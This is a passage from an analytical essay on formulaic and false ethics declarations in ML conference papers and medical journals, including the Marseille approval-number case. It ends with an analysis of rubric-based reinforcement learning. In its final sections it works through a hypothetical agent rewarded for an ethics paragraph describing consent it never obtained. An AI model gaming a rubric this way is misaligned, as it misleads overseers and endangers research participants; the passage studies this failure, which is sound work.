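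The motive is uncertain too. In most of the histories, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasized ethics gave the paper a 6, and the reviewers who didn't mention the concern gave it a 4 or 5. Authors in that position would naturally spend the next few months on the problems that led to the paper's rejection. They might have meant the concession when they made it and then run out of time or space. Others never accepted the criticism and argued in their rebuttals that it was a dispute about the conventions of their discipline.

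Nishi and colleagues invited authors from all 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. One said the revisions mostly added tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and thought peer review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. None of the quoted remarks describes making an ethical promise and then dropping it, so the evidence for that pattern comes only from the review histories.

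The remaining interviewee is harder to classify. This author accepted several of the reviewers' concerns as fair but called the central criticism "really about my presentation". Yet the team had cut material that reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, changes that went beyond presentation. Authors may separate the research from the paper less sharply than the five codes do.

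### What the reviewers asked for

A change to the text alone may be what the reviewer requested. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. These included every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but only those rejected papers whose authors had agreed to publication. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers remained private.

About 70% of the reviews raised questions of ethical judgement, such as whether a system would perpetuate racial bias or help with surveillance, or whether the authors should have used a controversial dataset. Another 22% concerned compliance with conference policies, most often missing details of ethics approval. One paper used data from monkeys and stated that the local authorities had approved the protocol, but its authors answered "not applicable" to the checklist question about review boards.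 The ethics reviewer wanted a fuller account.

Two thirds of the reviews (64 of 96) recommended adding something to the paper, and only six recommended removing something. In 51% of reviews, the reviewer asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, and in 27% to do something to mitigate it. One reviewer wrote that a paper with no impact statement could add a discussion to its conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper". Another wrote that the authors did not have to fix two ethical problems, but should be able to say how the problems affected the value of their model.

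Some of the additions reviewers requested required more than new text. One reviewer asked how well a method worked on different people's faces, which the authors could answer only by analysing their results again. Some requests for removal were minor, such as one about the genders of the people in a dating example. Others concerned the research itself, including a recommendation to drop experiments that predicted whether a face was attractive.

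These figures make the 153 rhetorical changes at ICLR look less evasive. The five codes record what authors changed, not what reviewers requested, so an author who was asked for a paragraph on misuse and wrote a good one counts as having changed mainly the wording. If ICLR reviewers made similar requests, many of these authors did everything they were asked to do. The process would still have left the research unchanged, but the reviewers would be as responsible for that as the authors.

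In 2021, authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they accepted at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and said they had used it only because an earlier conference paper had. Bengio and colleagues found a lower response rate across the whole conference, with replies to 31% of 452 ethics reviews.

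NeurIPS only checked whether authors had followed the recommendations when it had made acceptance conditional on them. Otherwise, an author could promise a change and then publish the paper without making it. The final papers are public, so somebody could compare them with the 56 replies to see which promises the authors kept.

### When acceptance depended on the change

Conditional acceptance gives reviewers leverage until the authors revise the paper, and authors nearly always comply. In 2021, NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers for ethical reasons and eventually accepted them all. The 2021 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) conditionally accepted seven, and NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that six were eventually accepted. Together, the two conferences accepted 14 of the 15 papers.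 By comparison, the research changed in 17% of resubmitted ICLR papers.

The two figures measure different things, because most of the NAACL conditions required text. Authors had to clarify how they had treated human subjects, what a review board had approved, or whether their data collection complied with a website's terms of service. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reproduces a sample letter whose only condition is a "more robust discussion of ethical considerations", covering who might be harmed if the technology failed and how malicious users might exploit it. A specific and honest answer would be useful to readers, but the authors could meet the condition without changing the system.

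Asking authors for facts can still have consequences, because an author who has to explain how participants were paid may have to admit a problem. NAACL rejected one of its seven papers but doesn't say why.

The deadline for final versions limits what changes reviewers can require as a condition of acceptance. The Association for Computational Linguistics' *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) describe 28 conditional acceptances at its main conference that year. Authors learned of the conditions on 5 May and had to submit final versions by 1 June. Few teams could collect a new dataset in four weeks. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and the chairs had judged that its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline. Conditional acceptance therefore tends to go to papers with problems that authors can fix quickly, which partly explains the high rate of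 compliance.

NAACL's ethics chairs point out that if researchers have collected data in a way that violates people's privacy, nothing they write in an ethics section can remedy it. The conference's programme chairs, Hakkani-Tur and colleagues, thought that a fuller discussion would satisfy most objections about a paper's implications, but that in some cases the authors would need to "re-think the research".

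The ACL committee also produced boilerplate. So many papers raised the same concerns, including crowdworkers' pay and data privacy, that the committee wrote standard review texts and recommended that its successors do the same. This was a sensible way to treat authors consistently and handle 247 referred papers. But an author who gets a standard paragraph about privacy has little reason to reply with anything more specific.

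*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) reports that USENIX Security, a computer security conference, made ethics sections mandatory for 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Several of the 20 security researchers interviewed for the paper warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, with authors getting language models to write the section for them. The interviews don't show how often this happens.

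### Conditions on funding

Stanford University has tried making ethics review a condition of research funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a panel that reviewed 41 proposals for AI research before the university released the grants. Applicants had to name the risks to society and explain which design decisions would reduce them. The organisers added the second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

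The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones for further work. It asked one team, which was developing AI tutors, how it would avoid helping schools replace teachers. The team committed to designing the system for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing it with diverse groups of students. These commitments concerned the research itself, and the team made them before building anything.

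Another team wanted to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. Its first statement said only that it would take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team described how it would protect its data but not what would happen once companies sold the technology. The team finally agreed that every paper from the project would explain the privacy features of its design and why they mattered, and the panel recommended the grant. Part of what the panel obtained was therefore a promise of more text, even though the university had not yet released the money.

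In a survey of the small-grant applicants, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects replied, and some applicants had chosen the programme because of the ethics review, so the survey probably overstates the influence. Bernstein and colleagues also had no measure of what the researchers would have done without the panel. The university planned to examine the commitments each year as part of the grant report, so it could check whether the tutoring team had kept the teacher in the room.

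## Do ethics declarations in journals match what was done?

A declaration of ethics approval, unlike a prediction of impact, describes a past event that the committee should have on record. Researchers who wrote to the committees named in one journal could confirm only a third of the approvals, mostly because committees were hard to find or unable to answer. At one French institute, investigators who obtained the approval documents found hundreds of papers citing approvals for different research.

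### What journals require and what authors report

Many medical journals follow the ICMJE, which expects authors to seek ethics approval and disclose financial relationships that could bias their work. Since 2018 it has also required authors reporting clinical trials to state whether they will share their data, though they may decline to share it. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, journals should not publish research that breaks the code's principles.

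*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) extended CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reports of randomised trials. It added an item on whether an ethics committee approved the study, and which one, and another on where readers can find the participants' data. An author can satisfy the approval item by naming a committee, without giving a reference number or showing anyone the approval document.

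Most authors now comply with rules like these. *Reporting of ethical approval and informed consent in clinical research* (Wu, Howarth and colleagues, 2019) covers all 1,284 clinical studies that five leading nursing journals published from 2015 to 2017, 93.7% of which mentioned ethics approval. The table compares this figure with some of the earlier counts the paper cites.

| Papers examined | Mentioned ethics approval |
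|---|---|
| Clinical trials in five leading medical journals, before 1997 | 69% |
| Clinical trials in the same five journals, after 1997 | 82% |
| Research on people in five general medical journals (study from 2006) | 69% |
| Clinical research in three European ear, nose and throat journals | 50% |
| Surgical trials | 88% |
| Clinical trials in 12 Chinese nursing journals | 26% |
| Clinical research in five international nursing journals, 2015–2017 | 94% |

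Only the top two rows compare the same journals over time. The others mix specialties and types of study, so we can't use them to measure how fast reporting rose. The rate within the nursing journals did not change between 2015 and 2017. Reporting still seems to have risen overall, but we can't tell how much of the rise came from researchers seeking approval more often and how much from researchers mentioning approval they would have obtained anyway.

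Fewer authors gave details. In the nursing journals, 1,144 studies reported committee approval. Of these, 92.5% named the committee, but only 37.1% gave a reference number. Another 59 studies reported that approval was waived or unnecessary. Of the 1,037 prospective studies that mentioned consent, 36% reported only that participants had agreed, without specifying whether they signed a form, answered aloud or returned a questionnaire. Wu and colleagues point out that reporting informed consent does not establish that participants were informed.

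### Writing to the committees

The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* had an unusually good reason to want more detail, because it had retracted eight articles by the German anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt for falsely declaring ethics approval. Zoccatelli, Tramèr and Elia (2018), in *Identification of ethics committees based on authors' disclosures*, report that 18 journals had to retract almost 90 of his articles after his former institution investigated his research and found that most of his studies had no formal approval.

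Boldt's articles said vaguely that the local ethics committee had approved the study. Honest authors have presumably written the same sentence many times, so a reader could not have told him apart from them by his wording. The institution had to compare his claims with its own records.

Missing approval also led to the discovery of a much larger fraud by Scott Reuben, who ran a pain clinic at a Massachusetts hospital. At the hospital's research week, he presented two studies that no committee had approved. The investigation that followed found invented data and patients in more than 20 articles.

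In July 2010 the journal began asking authors for the ethics committee's name and address, its chair's name, the protocol number and the approval date. The editors hoped to discourage people from submitting unapproved studies and to let others trace the committee later. Zoccatelli and colleagues, who included the journal's editor-in-chief, tested whether the committees could be traced.

The researchers examined all 76 articles from 2011 that needed ethics approval under Swiss law and found that 74 declared it. They then searched online for each ethics committee, in several languages, and asked whether it had approved the study, sending up to two reminders.

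| Outcome | All 74 articles | All five details given (34) | Four or fewer given (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers identified the committee | 59% | 74% | 48% |
| Committee answered | 49% | 53% | 45% |
| Committee confirmed its approval | 32% | 44% | 23% |

For 30 of the articles without a confirmation, the researchers never found a committee to ask, and for another eight they got no answer, so the 32% does not mean that two thirds of the declarations were false. For the remaining 12, committees answered but did not confirm the declaration. Four had trouble with their archives, two in Austria cited data protection, and two in France passed the letter to their chairs, one of them also requesting the researchers' CVs. An Indian committee promised a reply but never sent one. Two others doubted that they were the responsible committee or that the study had needed approval, which is the closest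 any of them came to contradicting an author.

In the last case, from Poland, the researchers wrote to the committee, but the article's first author replied. He sent what appeared to be an approval for a larger study, and explained that the published data came from that study and that the committee had not required a separate approval. This could well be true, and it shows that a valid approval need not mention the paper that cites it.

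Committees confirmed approval more often when authors had given all five details. Some of that difference arises because details make a committee easier to find. But the gap remains among committees that answered, which confirmed approval for 15 of the 18 articles that gave all five details and 9 of the 18 that did not. Zoccatelli and colleagues suggest that authors with a genuine approval may be more willing to give its details, but add that their study does not prove this. The numbers are small, and the authors were working under a rule that was only months old. Once authors know that a journal wants a protocol number, those without approval can supply one too.

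### One approval number on 258 papers

The IHU Méditerranée Infection, a research hospital for infectious diseases in Marseille, became famous in 2020 when its director, Didier Raoult, promoted the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. Critics then began reading the hospital's earlier papers, and some noticed that many of them gave the same ethics approval number.

In *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023) found that number, 09-022, in 248 papers from 2009 to 2021. The papers covered stool, urine, vaginal secretions and surgical samples from people including children, obese patients and healthy volunteers, in countries such as France, Senegal, Niger, Gabon and Saudi Arabia. The investigators added papers with other apparent problems, including 39 that gave no approval number, for a total of 456. They wrote to the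 85 journals concerned, and 19 replied.

A repeated approval number isn't wrongdoing in itself. Frank and colleagues accept that researchers may reuse an approval if the results come from samples that the committee originally approved and the work complies with local law. They had seen only an outline of document 09-022, so they inferred from the variety of the papers that no single approval could plausibly cover them all.

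### The case for the institute

The preprint *Scientific Journals Can Be Misled by Unjustified Ethical Alerts* (2024), which had not been peer reviewed, gives the fullest innocent explanation. It relies on a distinction in French law. Research on people needs approval from a regional committee that is independent of the researchers' institution. Laboratory work on existing samples, which a doctor took for treatment or another team collected earlier, does not need this approval.

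The preprint classifies only seven of the 248 papers as research on people. It counts 223 that describe newly discovered bacteria, which researchers had grown from earlier samples and stored. On this account, 09-022 was an optional opinion from the institute's own ethics committee rather than a compulsory approval. It confirmed that the law allowed this kind of laboratory work, and any number of papers could cite it as long as the law stayed the same.

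Some official statements support part of this. The preprint quotes a report by the government's social affairs inspectorate, which examined 140 of the institute's studies and found that only 19 fell under the law on human research. It also quotes the French health minister, who told a senator in 2023 that human waste is a thing, not a person, so research on it is not research on human beings. The laboratory had long taken the same view of stool samples, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Two Marseille IHUMI AMU papers retracted by Scientific Reports* (2023).

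According to the preprint, the institute's researchers attracted suspicion partly because they gave more detail than was customary. It says most French teams write only that their local committee approved the work. If the institute's researchers had done the same, nobody could have searched for the number.

### What the approval documents covered

Three years after the first study, the investigators had obtained the document itself. In *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance*, Frank, Bik and colleagues (2026) describe using a French public-records procedure to request the 68 approvals cited in the papers they considered suspect. They obtained 23 through that procedure and other routes.

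Document 09-022 concerned growing bacteria from human stool samples in the bacteriology laboratory of one Marseille hospital, and it excluded taking samples specially for research. By April 2026, 258 papers had cited it, two of them submitted after the French press reported the problem. Frank and colleagues judged that at least 235 fell outside its scope, 15 might fit, and eight gave too little information to tell. The mismatches included 23 papers reporting vaginal swabs and 13 reporting urine samples. Another 100 described stool from people who were clearly healthy and so were unlikely to have given it in the course of treatment.

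This answers one of the preprint's arguments but not the other. Even if the law required no approval for most of these papers, a document about stools in a Marseille hospital did not cover vaginal swabs or samples from another continent. The authors could have written that no approval was needed, a statement that appears in 59 nursing papers. But a wrong citation does not prove that anyone mistreated the participants. The preprint lists approvals from committees in Saudi Arabia, Gabon and elsewhere for the studies that originally collected the samples, and Frank and colleagues did not assess whether foreign approvals were valid.

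Some of the other approvals are harder to explain. One was for a trial of insecticide-treated clothing against body lice among homeless people, which ended in 2012. Researchers also cited it in 18 unrelated studies, including one on tuberculosis screening published in 2021. Another approval covered joint fluid from children, and researchers cited it for throat swabs from 7,217 healthy children in Israel. A third, from January 2020, was for a survey of why people medicate themselves. Researchers cited it for a study that gave hydroxychloroquine and an antibiotic to 80 Covid-19 patients, although the committee had approved the survey before the institute began investigating the drug.

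The 23 documents corresponded to 374 papers, and Frank and colleagues found that at least 304 of these (81%) described work that the cited approval did not cover. Elsewhere in the article, they give 283 (76%). All 374 papers came from a list of 853 that the investigators already considered problematic, so neither percentage is an error rate for the institute. The 304 papers are about 17% of the 1,807 publications on human participants that they screened. That is a minimum, because they never saw the other 45 approvals.

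The assessors were critics of the institute, and only some papers were checked independently by two of them. When two assessments differed, they kept the milder one, and they dropped 18 papers after editors had cleared them. Two of the institute's authors cited a very different result in a preprint they later withdrew. An ethics committee at Aix-Marseille University, the institute's close partner, had examined 269 papers and found possible problems in two. Outside bodies have mostly sided with the critics. The same university commissioned a detailed report, *Ethical assessment of 8 papers* (2023). According to Frank and colleagues' summary, six of the papers lacked the approval that French law required and one lacked informed consent. The eighth cited the wrong committee decision, and its authors could not produce the right one. Journals have retracted all eight.

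A paper could truthfully report the local committee's approval even though nobody independent had examined the study plan. Government inspectors found that the committee's six members were close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research. They also found that the committee's form did not describe the study protocol or the patients' condition, so members could hardly judge how researchers would carry out a study.

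Asking for the approval document does not entirely solve the problem either. In one study, researchers took rectal and vaginal swabs from students at the institute. The ethics committee's original opinion was favourable only if an independent committee also approved. According to an inspection report by the French medicines agency, the version the institute supplied differed from the original and read as a final approval. The agency stopped the study.

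### How journals responded

By April 2026, journals had issued 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern, which warn readers of unresolved doubts. Papers citing 09-022 had received 11 retractions and 149 expressions of concern, so editors have reached a final verdict on very few of them. Retraction Watch's *Embattled researcher Didier Raoult earns dozens more expressions of concern* (2024) reports that Elsevier, which publishes many of the papers, appointed a hospital microbiologist as an independent ethics adviser. Elsevier's investigation was still unfinished in 2026.

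Retraction notices from PLOS, another publisher, show how hard some declarations were to defend. In one exchange, a university representative told the editors that the study was retrospective and needed no written consent, and that the authors had wrongly described it as prospective, meaning that they had recruited people and then collected data. The editors found that this account did not fit the reported data. If the representative had been right, the ethics declaration could have stood, but the description of the method would have been wrong. In another, a representative argued that collecting lice from people's bodies was not research on people, and the editors disagreed.

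Elsevier also retracted the institute's best-known paper, the March 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine in 36 patients. Superinteressante's *Primeiro estudo que promoveu hidroxicloroquina contra Covid-19 é “despublicado”* (2024) reports that the publisher could not confirm that the researchers had ethics approval before they began. The publisher also concluded that patients should have given specific consent to an antibiotic that some received, because combining it with hydroxychloroquine was not standard treatment in southern France at the time. The ethics declaration was only part of the case against the paper, since three of its authors had raised concerns about its methods.

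The institute's current director, Pierre-Edouard Fournier, responded to the 2026 study by saying that some samples, such as stool, had needed no prior approval. He added that the institute had since adopted many recommendations and that nobody had found a breach of research integrity or ethics since then, according to La Santé Publique's *IHU de Marseille* (2026). Fournier is an author of one of the disputed papers, an analysis of virus samples from 24,181 patients. The Frontiers Editorial Office warned readers in its *Expression of Concern* (2025) that that paper's approval number, 2020-016-03, had also appeared in a series of other studies.

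### Formulaic is not the same as false

Boldt's declarations were so vague that nobody could trace the committee. The Marseille papers named a committee and gave an approval number, 09-022, but authors reused that number unchanged in 258 papers on different people, samples and countries. It therefore fits the definition of boilerplate better than Boldt's wording does. An approval number looks specific because it is supposed to depend on the study. When authors paste it in regardless of the study, readers learn no more about the work than they would from "the local committee approved this".

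Standard wording is harmless when the fact behind it is true, so we can learn almost nothing about how many declarations are false by counting how many share a phrase. A specific-looking detail is little better as evidence, which matters for a rubric. All 258 papers would meet a criterion such as "gives an ethics approval number", and most would probably meet a stricter one that also required the committee's name. A grader would need document 09-022 to separate the 15 papers that might fit it from the 235 that do not. Journals kept accepting and printing the number for twelve years, presumably because their editors looked for a number and did not ask what it referred to.

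This evidence shows that people can get false declarations past journals hundreds of times, but it doesn't show that many declarations, let alone most, are false. Investigators looked at Marseille and Boldt's hospital because they were already suspicious, and the one study that examined a journal's articles without selecting suspicious ones could not settle most of its cases.

### Data on request and competing interests

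"The data are available on reasonable request" is probably the best-known formula in these declarations, and readers can test it by asking for the data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) did so in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They requested data for 1,792 articles that BioMed Central published in January 2019 with statements indicating that the authors would share it. Only 123 requests (6.8%) produced any data, and the rest were declined or never answered.

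That result is much worse than the anaesthesiology study's, and harder to excuse, because the authors were answering for their own promise and not for a committee's archive. Some must still have had innocent reasons for not replying. People change jobs and email addresses, and a consent form may not allow a researcher to send patients' data to a stranger. Of the 254 authors who replied, almost half provided the data. But a promise that fails nine times in ten is of little use to readers, whatever the reasons. The promise is also hard to break, because it covers only "reasonable" requests and an author can always call a request unreasonable.

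Careful researchers also use the stock wording that material is available on reasonable request. Frank and colleagues published the data behind their 2026 study but kept their correspondence with editors private. They wrote that the correspondence was available on reasonable request, and nothing suggests they would refuse.

Competing interests are easier to check where companies publish what they pay. In *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians*, Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2009) compared the payments that five makers of artificial hips and knees reported for 2007 with what the recipients disclosed at a large orthopaedic conference the following year. Physicians disclosed 245 of 344 payments, leaving 29% undisclosed. Among payments directly related to the topic of the presentation, about 21% were undisclosed. These were conference disclosures, so the rate in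 journals could be higher or lower.

The physicians who explained an omission most often said that the payment was unrelated to their topic. That excuse is weaker where the payment was related, but it reveals a difficulty with checking declarations against payment registers. A register shows who received money, while "no competing interests" is usually also a judgement about whether the money was relevant. PLOS faced a similar problem in Marseille, where it found undeclared conflicts of interest with drug companies as well as reused approval numbers, according to Times Higher Education's *Concerns over dozens of papers from Marseilles medical institute*. Its editors could verify a payment from a company's records, but they still had to decide whether an author should have declared it.

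## Why does rewarding a statement produce a formula?

Sociologists and economists had explanations for empty compliance long before any conference asked for an impact statement. In the sociological explanation, organisations adopt a procedure because outsiders expect it, then carry on working as before. In the economic one, people have limited time and are paid for only part of their job. Neither explanation requires dishonesty. For a language model trained on a rubric, the explanation depends on arithmetic instead of motives, and a small example can show how a formula could earn the highest score.

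### Keeping up the form

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why schools, hospitals and government offices have so many policies and departments that seem to make little difference to the work. They argued that organisations adopt formal rules partly because other people regard them as proper, and not only to coordinate complicated activities, as the standard explanation held. A firm that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. An econometric forecast makes a business plan more respectable, even if nobody reads the forecast. The organisation gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the rule or practice works.

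Applying the rules closely causes trouble because they are too general to fit every case. A compulsory curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular class. But an organisation would lose support if it rejected the rules, and legitimacy if it openly admitted to ignoring them. Meyer and Rowan thought the stable solution was decoupling, in which the organisation keeps its formal structure but doesn't make daily work follow it. Goals become vague, and managers avoid collecting figures that would show how well the work is going.

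Decoupling, the separation of rule from practice, lasts because both insiders and outsiders avoid inspecting what is done. Inspection could expose the gap, and it implies distrust of the staff. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments also tend to accept credentials and stated goals at face value. Ethics statements fit this description well, since NeurIPS promised not to reject papers over them and medical journals accepted approval numbers that did not match the study.

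Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as simple fraud, because they observed that people who publicly commit to a rule often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Trusting them to do so, they suggested, may be the most reasonable policy when the rule fits the work badly. A researcher who pastes in a stock sentence about privacy may still be scrupulous with data. The sentence would then be true, but it is decoupled from conduct because it would have been the same however the researcher handled the data.

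Their paper presents a theory with illustrations and proposes tests, but does not carry them out. One proposed test was whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. The theory is also about organisations, and a paper's authors are a much smaller group with less to coordinate.

Decoupling alone doesn't explain why the texts are so alike. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argue that in highly structured fields, people's individual efforts to deal rationally with uncertainty and constraint often add up to uniformity. Most respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of machine-learning researchers were unsure how reviewers would judge a statement and wanted examples. It is sensible for each author to imitate a text that has already passed, and when thousands do so, the statements become formulaic.

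### Paying for half the job

If text and conduct are fully decoupled, asking for a statement neither improves nor harms conduct. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) develops a model in which it can do either. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills tested. One teacher in South Carolina gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general point is that when a job has several parts, pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

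A simplified version of the model has two tasks. A researcher puts effort *s* into an ethics statement and effort *c* into conduct, at a total cost of

½(s² + c²) + ksc.

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the one before. The number *k*, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If *k* is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, for instance because both have to fit into the same week. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when writing about consent reminds the author to ask for it.

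A conference rewards the statement at a rate of β per unit. It can't observe conduct, so it pays nothing for it, but the researcher cares about conduct anyway and values each unit at *b*. (Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without being paid to.) The researcher then chooses *s* and *c* to make this as large as possible:

βs + bc − ½(s² + c²) − ksc.

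At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either task costs exactly what it brings in, so β = s + kc and b = c + ks. Solving the two equations gives

c = (b − kβ)/(1 − k²) and s = (β − kb)/(1 − k²),

provided that both come out positive. If the formula for *s* gives a negative number, the researcher writes nothing and conduct is simply *b*. The table sets *b* to 1.

| Reward for the statement (β) | Conduct if k = 0.5 | Conduct if k = 0 | Conduct if k = −0.5 |
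|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, a larger reward for the statement leads the researcher to put less effort into conduct, and eventually none, even though they care about it as much as before. When *k* is zero, the researcher writes more but behaves the same, which is decoupling. When writing helps conduct, a larger reward improves both.

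Defenders and critics of impact statements in effect disagree about the sign of *k*. Supporters who say that writing a statement prompts reflection imply that *k* is negative, while critics who say it distracts from real safeguards imply that *k* is positive. If *k* is negative, the requirement could work even on people with no interest in ethics. With *b* at 0, *k* at −0.5 and β at 1, conduct is 0.67, because some care makes the rewarded statement easier to write.

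The sign of *k* also affects how much a conference should reward the statement. In this version of the model, if the conference can measure the statement without error, the best β equals the value it places on a unit of statement minus *k* times the value it places on a unit of conduct. Suppose it values statements at 0.2 and conduct at 1. If *k* is −0.5, the best β is 0.7, more than three times the statement's own value. If *k* is 0.5, the best β is −0.3, so the conference should offer no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why contracts for remodelling a house rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the builder would neglect these to collect the bonus.

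Two features of the NeurIPS requirement weaken both effects. First, the conference required a statement but accepted almost any, so extra effort on it earned no extra reward. If meeting the requirement takes a fixed effort of 0.1, an author with nothing else to gain puts in exactly that much, and with *k* at 0.5, conduct falls only from 1 to 0.95. Second, authors wrote the statement quickly and after finishing the research, so it could neither displace nor prompt much care. The model therefore predicts minimal statements and unchanged research. That is roughly what the evidence from 2020 suggests, though simple indifference would produce the same result.

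### Turning a rubric into a score

A model in training does not divide a working week between tasks, so the cost function has no obvious counterpart. Its training depends on which outputs score higher than others, and those scores depend on how a program combines the grader's marks.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual method, explicit aggregation, in which the reward is the share of available points that the answer earns. If all the weights are positive, this is

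R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ),

where each *w* is a criterion's weight and each *g* is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The same paper also tested implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. Rubrics can include negative weights for faults as well. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that awards points for avoiding them, but every weight in the rubrics they used for training was positive.

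Because the reward is a sum of scores on separate criteria, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical requirement and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones, and that training to maximise expected reward favours this. Under a journal's rule on ethics approval, by contrast, good results are not supposed to compensate for a missing approval.

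How much a criterion counts also depends on how the grader scores it, not just on its weight. Some graders score each criterion on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that such a grader may correctly score met criteria above unmet ones, but with a wider gap for some criteria than for others. Meeting one criterion then adds more to the reward than meeting another with the same weight. It is probably easier to tell whether a report mentions consent than whether it answers its research question well. If the grader's scores have a wider gap for the easier criterion, mentioning consent will count for more than its weight suggests.

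### Turning a score into an update

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question.
2. The grader, or another source of reward, scores every answer.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so an answer does well only by beating the others.
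4. The program divides each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the policy so that the tokens (words or parts of words) in answers with a positive advantage become more likely in that context, and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

As a formula, the advantage is

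A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

Two restraints keep the policy from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any token. The other, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. An older method, PPO, needed a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves much memory and computation.

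When each answer gets a single score, every token in it receives the same advantage. If a report describes a careless study and ends with a high-scoring ethics paragraph, the update reinforces both the paragraph and the decisions that led to the careless study. The effect on those decisions evens out only over many reports, because careful studies with the same paragraph get the same bonus. In the long run, the policy moves according to average differences in reward.

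### An invented example

Suppose a developer is training an AI agent to carry out studies with human participants and write reports on them, using a hypothetical rubric. A report earns 5 points if it answers the research question. It can earn another 5 from three ethics items, all of which one paragraph can meet. These items are scored on whether the report includes certain information: 2 points for describing how participants gave consent, 2 for naming the risks to them, and 1 for explaining how the researchers protected the data.

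The agent can collect data carefully, by asking everyone and leaving out people who decline, or carelessly, by using whatever it can get. Careless collection yields more data and answers the research question with probability 0.8, compared with 0.6 for careful collection. The grader makes no mistakes, but it sees only the report.

| Data collection | Ethics paragraph | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
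| Careless | No | 0.40 |
| Careless | Yes | 0.90 |
| Careful | No | 0.30 |
| Careful | Yes | 0.80 |

Including the ethics paragraph raises the expected reward by 0.50, while doing the study carefully lowers it by 0.10. The highest expected score therefore goes to a report that describes consent the agent never obtained. No item in the rubric penalises care, but careful studies score lower because they answer the question less often. The three ethics items can't make up the difference because careless studies earn those points too.

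Suppose that at the start the agent writes the paragraph in half of its reports and, independently, collects data carefully in half of its studies. In a large group, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.34. Including the paragraph raises a report's advantage by an average of 1.47, while careful data collection lowers it by 0.29, so training strongly reinforces the paragraph and slightly discourages care.

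Before long, almost every report contains the paragraph and earns the same 0.50 for it, which disappears when the program subtracts the group average. The ethics items still make up half the rubric, but they no longer affect training. The policy can now learn only from whether a report answers the research question, and careless studies do that more often.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this remaining difference larger. The paragraph no longer causes variation in reward, so the standard deviation drops to about 0.23. Care still lowers the reward by 0.10, but it now lowers the advantage by 0.44, about 50% more than at the start.

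Giving the ethics items more weight would make the paragraph spread faster but leave the eventual pressure against care unchanged. If those items counted for 9 of every 10 points and the research question for only 1, care would lower the reward by only 0.02. But once every report had the paragraph, care would still lower the advantage by 0.44, because the standard deviation would be smaller in the same proportion.

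*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, also notes that GRPO in effect divides each group's update by the standard deviation of its rewards, which can distort training when reward sizes are meant to express priorities. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already criticised the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant without it. In the example, Dr. GRPO would keep the penalty for care at 0.10 throughout, or at 0.02 under the second set of weights, so the developer's priorities would count again but care would still be penalised.

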